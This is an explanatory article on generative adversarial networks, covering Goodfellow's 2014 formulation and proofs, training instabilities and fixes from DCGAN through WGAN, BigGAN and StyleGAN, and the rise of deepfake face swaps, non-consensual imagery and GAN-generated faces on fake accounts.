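# Generative adversarial networks: Goodfellow's 2014 framework, deepfakes, and the shift to diffusion models

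## 2014: two networks trained against each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic data, most often images, by training two neural networks against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Each network improves in response to the other, and the goal is a generator whose images the discriminator can no longer tell from real ones.

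Ian Goodfellow, then finishing a doctorate at the Université de Montréal, and seven co-authors introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. By 2019 GANs could produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps, have since overtaken them, though some other image generators still use adversarial training as a component.

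### Generative models before GANs

A generative model starts from a set of examples, such as photographs of faces, and treats them as draws from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) uses the term for any model that learns to estimate that distribution. The model may give a formula for the probability of every possible image, or it may only be able to draw new samples.

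The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters to give the training examples the highest possible probability. A Boltzmann machine, one of the main deep generative models of the time, gives each image a weight, which must be divided by the total weight of all possible images to get a probability. That total is infeasible to compute directly, since there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. Researchers therefore approximated the calculation with Markov chains. They took a starting image and repeatedly changed it at random according to a fixed rule until the results amounted to fair draws from the model. Goodfellow notes that convergence can be very slow and that no clear test shows when a chain has converged, so people often stopped too early. Drawing a sample from the trained model also required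 a Markov chain. Models that produce one value at a time, each conditional on the values before it, avoid the infeasible sum but generate samples slowly. The speech model WaveNet (2016) needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio.

Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the idea for GANs came from an argument at a going-away party in Montreal in May 2014. Fellow students wanted to build a generator and check its output against real photographs, first for average brightness, then for the correlation between every pair of pixels, then for the product of every triplet. Goodfellow pointed out that a thousand-pixel image has about 166 million triplets, so a graphics card would run out of memory, and suggested having a second neural network learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand of them. The others replied that training one network was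 hard enough without training another inside the loop. Goodfellow went home, pieced together code from an earlier paper on classifiers, and had recognisable handwritten digits the same night. The objection was still fair, and Goodfellow now says the difficulty of training two networks together is a large part of why GANs eventually lost their lead.

### The game and the algorithm

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. As the police get better at spotting forgeries, the counterfeiters have to improve, until nobody can tell their notes from genuine ones.

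In mathematical terms, the generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers from some simple distribution, and outputs an image G(z). Because z is random the output is random too, so G defines a distribution over images, p_g, without anyone having to write it down. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the data. One formula, the value function, scores them both:

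V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images x in the left-hand term and over latent vectors z in the right-hand term. The logarithms are natural. If the discriminator scores a real image at 0.9, the image contributes log 0.9, or −0.105; if it scores the image at 0.1, the contribution is −2.303. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, V can never exceed zero, and it approaches zero only when the discriminator classifies every image correctly and with near certainty. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it.

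The training procedure, Algorithm 1 of the 2014 paper, repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a small batch of latent vectors, turn them into fakes, and draw an equal number of real examples.
2. Change the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V on this batch.
3. After k rounds of these two steps, draw a fresh batch of latent vectors.
4. Change the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

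Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update (k = 1), which required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would take far too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit.

In the last step, the generator learns through backpropagation, the usual method for computing how a network's output depends on each parameter. Backpropagation runs backwards through the discriminator to the pixels of the fake image, and from there into the generator. The gradient at each pixel gives the direction of change that would raise the fake's score. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about the data only through these gradients. Neither training nor sampling uses a Markov chain, and the trained generator makes an image in a single pass.

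A GAN gives no formula for p_g, so it cannot be used to calculate how probable a given image is. It also cannot generate discrete data such as words without an additional technique, because the gradient has to pass through the generator's output, which must therefore vary continuously.

### What the generator minimises

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator becomes as good as it can be. At any one image x, write a for p_data(x) and b for p_g(x). The image then contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D) to the value. The derivative with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero at D = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

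D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Now put this back into the value function. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2, so that each denominator equals 2m. Each of the two terms then yields a −log 2, and what remains is

V = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the mean of the two KL terms; it is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When the discriminator is optimal, the generator therefore minimises a measure of its distance from the data. The lowest possible value of the generator's objective is −log 4, about −1.386, reached only when p_g = p_data. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image.

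In an example with only two possible images, A and B, the data contain A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator produces each half the time. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and B a score of 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The value is −1.285, about 0.101 above the minimum. Because A has the higher score, the generator can lower its loss by producing A more often, which brings it closer to the data. If it moves to 70% A and the discriminator adjusts, the value falls to −1.373.

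If the discriminator does not adjust, however, its scores still favour A even after the generator reaches 80%, so the generator can keep lowering its loss until it produces A every time. A newly optimal discriminator would then put the value at −1.237, which is worse for the generator than at the start. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too long between discriminator updates. They called the resulting loss of variety, now known as mode collapse, "the Helvetica scenario".

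They also proved that training converges, under generous assumptions. For a fixed discriminator, the value function is linear in the generator's distribution p_g. Taking the maximum over all discriminators gives a convex function of p_g with a single minimum, which small enough downhill steps will reach. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that updates act directly on p_g. In practice, networks have finite capacity, the discriminator gets one small update at a time, and gradient descent changes the generator's parameters, in which the value function is generally not convex.

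A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (NeurIPS since 2018) objected that "basically this result says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the proof was meant to show that the training criterion is sensible. They argued that other criteria have similar proofs, even though optimisation of any actual model may get stuck. In the conference version, they concede that "the proofs do not apply" to real training and justify their method by how well such networks perform in practice.

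A toy game in Goodfellow's tutorial shows how training can fail to converge. One player controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients at the same time in very small steps, they circle that point forever without getting closer. The game lacks the inner loop of the proof, in which one player finds its best reply before the other moves. A lack of convexity is not the cause, because the product is linear in each variable.

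### A different loss for the generator

The value function has a more immediate problem early in training. The generator's first samples look nothing like the data, so the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. In that region log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, which gives the generator hardly any gradient to learn from.

The discriminator's last layer determines the size of the effect. It computes a raw score s, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so when the discriminator rates a fake at 0.01, the gradient has size 0.01.

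Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator should instead maximise log D(G(z)), or equivalently minimise −log D(G(z)). The slope of this loss with respect to s is −(1 − D), so the same fake now produces a gradient of size 0.99. Both losses push the score upwards, but the replacement produces its largest gradients for fakes that the discriminator rejects, while the original produces its largest for those that already pass. The gradients are equal at D = 0.5, and at D = 0.99 the original's has size 0.99 and the replacement's 0.01.

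With this change, the two networks no longer play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the derivation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence no longer describes what the generator minimises. Goodfellow calls the new loss heuristic, motivated only by the aim of giving each player a strong gradient when it is losing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't seem to explain why GAN images look sharp. Many researchers, including Goodfellow, had thought it did, because models that minimise KL(p_data ‖ p_g) tended to produce blurry pictures, but GANs later trained to minimise KL(p_data ‖ p_g) still produced sharp samples. At the time of the tutorial, Goodfellow considered the reason unclear.

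### The experiments, and how to score a generator

The 2014 experiments used three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). A GAN provides no likelihoods to compare with those of other models, so Goodfellow and colleagues estimated them with a Parzen window. They drew samples from the generator, placed a small Gaussian bump on each one and added up the bumps to get a density. They then reported the average logarithm of that density at the test images, where a higher value is better.

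| Model | MNIST | Toronto faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| Adversarial nets | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN beat its best rival on digits, 225 to 214, and came second on faces, 2057 to 2110, a gap no larger than the combined standard errors. Neither result is strong evidence. "Generative Adversarial Nets" says that this scoring method has rather high variance and works badly in high-dimensional spaces, but that Goodfellow and his colleagues knew of nothing better. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in a space of that size even a good sample rarely lands near any particular test image. The score also depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

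The pictures were more persuasive. Goodfellow and his colleagues printed random samples rather than the best ones, and set the nearest training image beside some of them to show that the network had not memorised its data. They made "no claim that these samples are better" than those of existing methods, only that they were at least competitive. The NIPS reviewers had mixed opinions. One found the theory "primitive" and the experiments "pretty basic" but wanted the paper accepted. Another thought it might not yet be strong enough and suggested resubmitting it to a later conference.

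A better yardstick came three years later. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the usual score for image generators. It compares images by their features in Inception-v3, an image classifier. One runs the real images through the classifier, records the activations of its last pooling layer, and computes their mean m_w and covariance matrix C_w. The same procedure on 50,000 generated images gives m and C. Then

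FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^(1/2))

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the classifier had only one feature, this would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Generated images with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, against real ones with 0 and 1, would score 9 + 1 = 10. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

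Heusel and colleagues tested FID by distorting photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in pictures of other things. FID rose steadily as the damage increased. The Inception Score, an earlier measure that doesn't use real images, fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell.

The formula also limits what FID can measure. It treats the features as Gaussian and compares only their means and covariances, so two collections that match on those score zero even if they differ in every other respect. A generator that reproduced its training photographs would score extremely well, because the real-image statistics come from the training set. The features come from an image classifier, so FID cannot be used for text, and Heusel and colleagues had to use a different measure for their own text experiment.

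### Priority and recognition

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked on competing networks in the early 1990s, disputes that the idea was new. Schmidhuber (2019) describes GANs as an application of artificial curiosity, a 1990 scheme in which one network generates outputs, another predicts their effects, and each minimises what the other maximises. If the "effect" of an output is 1 when it belongs to a given set and 0 when it does not, the result is a GAN. Schmidhuber later went further, telling Jazzyear that he already had what is now called a GAN in 1990. A reviewer of the 2014 conference paper asked about a different scheme of his, predictability minimisation (PM), and whether GANs should be called "inverse PM". Goodfellow and colleagues replied in the paper with three differences. Competition is the whole of training in a GAN, but in PM it only supplements another training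 goal. The networks in PM compete over single numbers, whereas a GAN's discriminator receives an entire image. Finally, they wrote, PM is not a minimax game. Schmidhuber rejects this last point. The other two differences still hold, but they don't apply to artificial curiosity, which looks more similar to GANs. Networks with opposed objectives clearly predate 2014, but using them to imitate a dataset depends on defining the effect as membership of that dataset, and Schmidhuber himself dates GANs to 2010 to 2014.

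Ten years later, the conference gave the paper one of two Test of Time awards, an exception to its usual single award. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, put the paper's citations at more than 85,000.

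## 2015–2019: from unstable training to photorealistic faces

The first GANs made small, rough pictures and were hard to train. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers identified several causes of failed training, changed the networks and loss functions in response, and raised the output from 32×32-pixel thumbnails to 1024×1024 portraits. Training commonly failed in three ways: the generator settled on a few kinds of image, the discriminator became too accurate to supply a useful gradient, or the two networks circled an equilibrium without reaching it.

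### How training fails

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, traced mode collapse to the discriminator scoring each image separately. If one kind of image currently gets high scores, the gradients for many different outputs point towards it, and nothing in the loss pushes those outputs apart. Once the outputs have become identical, the discriminator learns to reject them, but their gradients are also identical, so they all shift together towards another kind of image. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

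Goodfellow notes that complete mode collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with many images sharing the same colours or textures, or showing the same dog from different angles. He suggests that the order in which the two networks are optimised matters. In theory, the generator should do as well as possible against the best discriminator. Optimising it against a fixed discriminator instead rewards it for producing a single image. Gradient descent on both networks at once does not clearly favour either order.

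To stop generators from producing near-identical images, Salimans and colleagues introduced minibatch discrimination, which shows the discriminator how closely each image resembles the others in its batch. The discriminator can then easily reject a batch of near-identical fakes. Human judges told the resulting handwritten digits from real ones 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small colour photographs were harder to fake, and judges classified 78.7% of them correctly.

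Geometry explains why a discriminator can become too good for the generator to learn from. A generator that takes 100 random numbers can produce at most a 100-dimensional surface of images, while a colour image of 64×64 pixels has 12,288 values. Real photographs also seem to occupy a very thin part of that space. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a sizeable area, much as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that under these conditions there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero almost everywhere on both surfaces. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals log 2, its maximum, however close the surfaces are, so the generator could move much nearer to the data without changing its loss.

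Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generator's samples looked good. With the original loss, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by at least five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates.

The replacement loss from 2014, −log D, avoids the vanishing gradient but has other problems. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, its gradient is that of KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2·JSD. The minus sign means that the second term pushes the two distributions apart. The first term heavily penalises implausible images but only lightly penalises leaving out part of the data, and they thought this explained mode collapse. One reason to doubt this is that the derivation assumes both distributions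 have densities, which contradicts the rest of their argument. Another is Goodfellow's observation that GANs trained on the reverse divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_g), also collapse, even though that divergence penalises omissions heavily. There is stronger evidence that −log D is unstable. In the frozen-generator test, its gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the samples worse.

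In the xy game from the previous section, very small steps keep the players circling the equilibrium, but steps of a realistic size carry them away from it. Starting from (1, 0) with simultaneous steps of 0.1, they move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. One full turn takes about 63 steps, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) shows the same growing oscillation in a simulation.

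GAN training usually updates the two networks in turn, which is slightly more stable than updating them simultaneously. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), by Gidel, Berard and colleagues, proves that players who alternate in the xy game stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but don't converge to it. The average of their positions does converge. Many later GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN, generate images using a running average of the generator's weights.

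### DCGAN: rules for convolutional networks

The first widely useful remedy came from trial and error, before most of this theory existed. Image classifiers already relied on convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture, but attempts to build larger GANs from them had failed. After what they call extensive exploration, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found a family of designs that trained stably on several datasets. They named it DCGAN and gave five rules:

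- Let convolutions do the resizing, by moving the filter in larger or fractional steps, instead of using fixed pooling operations.
- Apply batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs to zero mean and unit variance across a batch, in both networks.
- Remove fully connected hidden layers.
- In the generator, use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and a bounded tanh function at the output.
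- In the discriminator, use leaky ReLU units, which let a fraction of negative inputs through.

Batch normalisation reduced mode collapse the most. Without it, deep generators tended to map every latent vector to the same point. Applying it to every layer made the samples oscillate, so Radford and colleagues left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first. Salimans and colleagues later suggested that it works because it lets the discriminator's response to one image depend on the rest of the batch, as minibatch discrimination does deliberately. Lowering the optimiser's momentum setting from the usual 0.9 to 0.5 also prevented oscillation.

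DCGAN produced 64×64-pixel bedrooms after training on about three million photographs. It also gave the first good evidence that a generator's latent vectors have a usable structure. Radford and colleagues averaged the latent vectors of three generated pictures of smiling women, did the same for women and men with neutral expressions, and computed "smiling woman" minus "neutral woman" plus "neutral man". From the resulting vector, the generator produced a smiling man. The arithmetic was unreliable when they used only one picture per concept, and they showed selected examples without reporting a success rate. A second experiment supports the idea that the network represents objects separately. They marked 52 windows in generated bedrooms, found the internal features that responded to them, and switched those features off. The generator then mostly drew other things where the windows had been.

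### The Wasserstein loss and gradient penalties

DCGAN's rules did not change the loss, so they did not solve the problem of the perfect discriminator. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth and the other is the shape it should take, this distance is the least work needed to reshape the pile, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

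"Wasserstein GAN" (2017) gives an example with two parallel lines. The data lie evenly along a vertical line at position 0, and the generator produces points along an identical line at position θ. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it falls steadily as the generator's line approaches the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 at every θ except 0, where it is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generator's line.

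Nobody can compute the cheapest rearrangement of a huge collection of images directly, but a mathematical identity makes it a task for a discriminator:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The maximum is taken over 1-Lipschitz functions f, whose values at any two images differ by no more than the distance between those images. The discriminator, renamed the critic, now outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. Because its slope is limited, the critic can't stay flat over real and fake images and change abruptly between them, so a better critic gives the generator a better gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update.

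To limit the critic's slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of its weights to the range −0.01 to 0.01 after every update, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Clipping worked well enough to train generators that failed under the standard loss. The critic's loss also fell as the pictures improved, so researchers could follow progress without inspecting samples. The team saw no mode collapse in any experiment, though their image tests covered only one dataset of bedrooms and three generator designs. Training was still sometimes unstable with high learning rates or a momentum-based optimiser.

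Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed what clipping does wrong. It drives most weights to the two ends of the allowed range and produces critics that are far too simple, and in deep networks the gradients either explode or vanish unless someone tunes the clipping range carefully. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

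10 · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a fake, and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the critic's score there. The target is 1 because the ideal critic has that slope almost everywhere along such lines.

Gulrajani and colleagues then trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small photographs, once with the new method, WGAN-GP, and once with the standard GAN loss. They measured success by Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many different classes among them. With a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP succeeded on 189 architectures and the standard GAN on 42. With a threshold of 7, the counts were 109 and 6. The researchers caution that they chose the set of architectures to show a regime where their method works. When both methods successfully trained the same architecture, image quality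 was about equal, and WGAN-GP took longer than DCGAN to reach that quality.

The Wasserstein loss does not stop GAN training from circling. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied a GAN with one parameter on each side. Every data point is the number 0, the generator always outputs a number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with adjustable slope. When θ is positive, the discriminator's line tilts in the direction that pushes θ down. The slope is steepest just as θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots, the line tilts the other way, and the cycle repeats. Starting the generator at exactly 0 does not solve the problem, because every slope then gives the discriminator the same score and nothing flattens the line. WGAN and WGAN-GP also fail to converge here with a fixed number of critic updates, because the best Wasserstein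 critic jumps between slopes of −1 and 1 as θ crosses zero, and a few small updates cannot change the slope that much.

Their remedy, the R1 penalty, charges the discriminator for any slope at the real images:

R1 = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. The target slope is now 0, which is correct at equilibrium, where real and generated images are indistinguishable and the discriminator should be flat. The equivalent in the xy game is a penalty of y²/2 on the player who controls y. With the same start and the same steps of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium after 100 steps is about 0.008 instead of 1.64.

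Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with the R1 penalty converges for general GANs if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the generator can match the data exactly. The proof does not cover training from a random start. In practice, R1 was only slightly better than its rivals on two-dimensional toy data, but on large image collections it kept training stable, while a GAN without a penalty quickly collapsed. R3GAN, introduced in 2024, again used this kind of penalty.

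### Growing the networks from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels

Large images make the overly accurate discriminator more of a problem, because extra detail makes fakes easier to detect. They also take up more memory, which forces smaller batches. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), by Karras, Aila and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described a way to train in stages. The researchers began with networks for 4×4-pixel images and real photographs shrunk to match. Once these had trained, they added layers to both networks to double the resolution, and repeated this until they reached 1024×1024.

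Adding a new layer with random weights all at once would damage what the older layers had learned. During each transition, the generator therefore outputs a blend of the enlarged old image and the new layer's image, with the new layer's share rising steadily from 0 to 1. All layers continue to train. The networks learn the overall structure of a face at low resolution, then the finer detail as resolution increases. Because most updates take place at low resolution, training was up to two to six times faster for comparable quality.

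To encourage variety in the generated images, Karras and colleagues simplified minibatch discrimination to one number. They measured how much each feature varies across a batch, averaged the results, and gave the average to the discriminator as an extra input. In tests on 128×128-pixel images, they measured the distance between small patches of real and generated images at several scales, where lower is better. Progressive growing alone reduced the average distance from 9.28 to 4.28 on faces and from 11.25 to 7.60 on bedrooms. A separate measure of similarity among the generated faces barely changed (0.2854 to 0.2838), so progressive growing seems to have improved realism more than variety.

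### BigGAN and the cost of scale

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories from dog breeds to vehicles, is much more varied than a set of faces that all look towards the camera. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a GAN called BigGAN on ImageNet, telling the generator which category to draw. Training used 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised processors. Raising the batch size from 256 images to 2,048 lowered the FID at 128×128 pixels from 18.65, the previous record, to 12.39. They conjectured that larger batches cover more of the data's variety and so give both networks better gradients. Making every layer 50% wider lowered the FID further, to 9.54. BigGAN did not need progressive growing, even at 512×512 pixels.

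BigGAN also used the truncation trick, which changes only how one samples from a finished generator. During training, each number in the latent vector comes from a normal distribution. Afterwards, one redraws any number whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold keeps vectors closer to the centre, where they are more typical of the generator's training inputs, so the images are cleaner but less varied.

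The headline FID of 7.4 comes from a deeper version, BigGAN-deep, with the truncation threshold set so that its Inception Score matched that of real photographs. Without truncation, the same model's FID was 5.7, which is the fairer comparison with the earlier 18.65. The Inception Score rose from 52.5 to 124.5 without truncation and to 166.5 with it.

Training became unstable again at this larger scale. It collapsed after 732,000 updates with the larger batch and after about 295,000 with the wider networks, so Brock and colleagues kept a copy of the model from just before the collapse. The R1 penalty at its recommended strength prevented collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45%, and even the weakest setting that prevented collapse cut it by 20%. They also found that the discriminator had memorised its training set, since it classified over 98% of the training photographs correctly but only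 50–55% of unseen ones, no better than chance. On a private collection of 292 million images, training stayed stable for much longer, which suggests that a shortage of data was part of the problem. BigGAN was good at generating dogs, which are common in ImageNet and recognisable by texture, but poor at crowds and human faces.

### StyleGAN

A convincing face generator came from the opposite choice, a single subject with carefully aligned photographs. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, kept the discriminator of the progressive GAN and redesigned the generator, now known as StyleGAN. It makes an image as follows:

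1. A mapping network of eight layers converts the latent vector z, 512 random numbers, into another list of 512 numbers, w.
2. A second network, the synthesis network, starts from a 4×4 grid of values that is the same for every image. Training sets these values, and they do not depend on z.
3. At each of the 18 layers between 4×4 and 1024×1024, w determines a "style", a scale and an offset for every feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter). The layer shifts and rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies it by the scale and adds the offset.
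4. Each layer also receives fresh random noise, a separate value for every pixel, which it adds to its feature maps in learned proportions.

Suppose a feature map has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A value of 5 becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and a style with scale 0.5 and offset 1 turns that into 1.5. Because the next layer normalises again, each style directly affects only one convolution, so styles from different faces can be combined at different resolutions. Taking the styles for 4×4 to 8×8 from another face changes pose, face shape and glasses; those for 16×16 to 32×32 change smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open; the rest mostly change the colours. The noise affects where individual hairs and freckles fall, but not identity.

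If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, the generator has to avoid that combination for every z it might receive, so the directions for hair length and sex become bent and tangled in the space of z. The mapping network can straighten those directions because its output vectors, w, need not follow a fixed distribution.

Karras and colleagues also published their training set, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which has 70,000 faces at 1024×1024 pixels. They collected permissively licensed photographs from Flickr, aligned and cropped them automatically, and paid online workers to remove statues and paintings. FFHQ has a wider range of ages, ethnicities, backgrounds and accessories than the earlier celebrity collection, CelebA-HQ, but it inherits Flickr's biases. The table shows the FID as they added each change in turn.

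| Generator | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| + retuned training | 6.11 | 5.25 |
| + mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 4.85 |
| + constant input | 5.07 | 4.88 |
| + noise | 5.06 | 4.42 |
| + mixing two latent vectors in training | 5.17 | 4.40 |

StyleGAN reduced the FID on FFHQ from 8.04 to 4.40, but 2.79 points of that 3.64-point drop came from retuning the baseline before any of the new architecture was added. The retuning included smoother resizing, twice as much training, and a switch from WGAN-GP to the 2014 generator loss with the R1 penalty, which kept FID improving for longer. Adding only the mapping network to a conventional generator gave an FID of 4.87, close to the 4.85 for mapping and styles together. The style-based design improved FID less than the retuning did, but it gave much greater control over the picture.

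The paper's sample faces use a form of truncation that pulls w towards its average, but its FID figures were calculated without it. In 2019 the website thispersondoesnotexist.com showed StyleGAN's faces to a wide audience.

Two successors to StyleGAN corrected visible flaws in its images. StyleGAN2 (2019) changed the normalisation step that had left droplet-shaped blemishes in many images. It also abandoned progressive growing, which tended to keep teeth and eyes in place while the rest of the face turned. StyleGAN3 (2021) redesigned the generator's filters so that fine detail such as beard hair moved with the skin instead of sticking to fixed pixel positions. This made the generator better suited to animation.

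## 2017–2026: deepfakes, invented faces and detection

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass as authentic. GANs produced most of the early portraits of people who do not exist. The videos that gave deepfakes their name were face swaps, which put one real person's face on another person's body or performance. The software behind them had no discriminator and so was not a GAN, though people often credit GANs with deepfakes in general.

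### The face swaps of 2017

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. *MesoNet* (2018), which introduced an early detector, dates the script behind such videos to autumn 2017 and explains that it trained two autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy.

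The two autoencoders shared one encoder, E, but had separate decoders, D_A and D_B. Training made D_A(E(x)) match x for pictures of person A, and D_B(E(x)) match x for pictures of person B. Because E encoded both people's faces, it learned a description that suited either face, including expression and lighting, while each decoder learned what one person looked like. Passing a frame of B through E and then D_A produces A's face with B's expression. The 2020 survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* gives the same account of the Reddit user's network.

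The confusion with GANs is understandable. *Deep Insights of Deepfake Technology* (2021) attributes FaceSwap, an open-source tool of the same kind, to "generative adversarial networks", then describes two encoder–decoder pairs with shared encoder parameters. The pairs train side by side, but neither evaluates the other's output, so their training is not adversarial.

Developers later added GANs to sharpen the result. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a strand of hair is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the encoder's description doesn't determine which. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that appears in neither version, and many such guesses produce a blur. A discriminator can learn that real hair doesn't look like that and push the decoder towards a definite choice. FaceSwap-GAN added an adversarial loss to the shared-encoder design for this reason,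 and DeepFaceLab, which became one of the most popular tools, offered one as an option. *DeepFaceLab* (2020) describes the results of the 2018 software as poor, but face swaps had done much of their early damage by then.

Most of that damage was sexual imagery made without consent. In September 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, reported in *The State of Deepfakes* that it had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December. It classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Its researchers counted videos on dedicated deepfake pornography sites, mainstream pornography sites and elsewhere online, then looked more closely at the people shown on five of the dedicated sites and 14 YouTube channels. Everyone in the pornographic sample was a woman. The 96% is a rough figure because the count missed videos shared privately and dedicated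 sites are easier to search than the rest of the internet. There is less doubt that the audience was large, since the four largest dedicated sites had more than 134 million views between them.

The well-known app DeepNude, which appeared in June 2019, used a GAN to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous creator told Vice that it relied on the GAN pix2pix, which converts one kind of image into another. The creator withdrew the app within days, but copies continued to circulate.

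### Invented faces on fake accounts

An invented face is a generated portrait of a person who does not exist, so making one requires no footage of a specific person. In February 2019 Phillip Wang, a software engineer at Uber, launched thispersondoesnotexist.com, which displayed a new StyleGAN face every time a visitor reloaded the page. Wang used a model that NVIDIA had just released to the public rather than training his own. The site showed people with no interest in machine learning that a computer could produce a convincing face on demand, for free. The pictures still often had faults near the edges, in backgrounds, earrings and partial images of a second person. An invented face also had an advantage over a stolen photograph on a fake account, because a reverse image search would not lead to a real person.

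The Associated Press reported an early case in June 2019. A LinkedIn profile listed Katie Jones as a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that employed nobody by that name. Its 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and an economist then under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve. Experts who examined the portrait for the AP concluded that a GAN had made it. They thought the profile looked like espionage, but nobody established who ran it.

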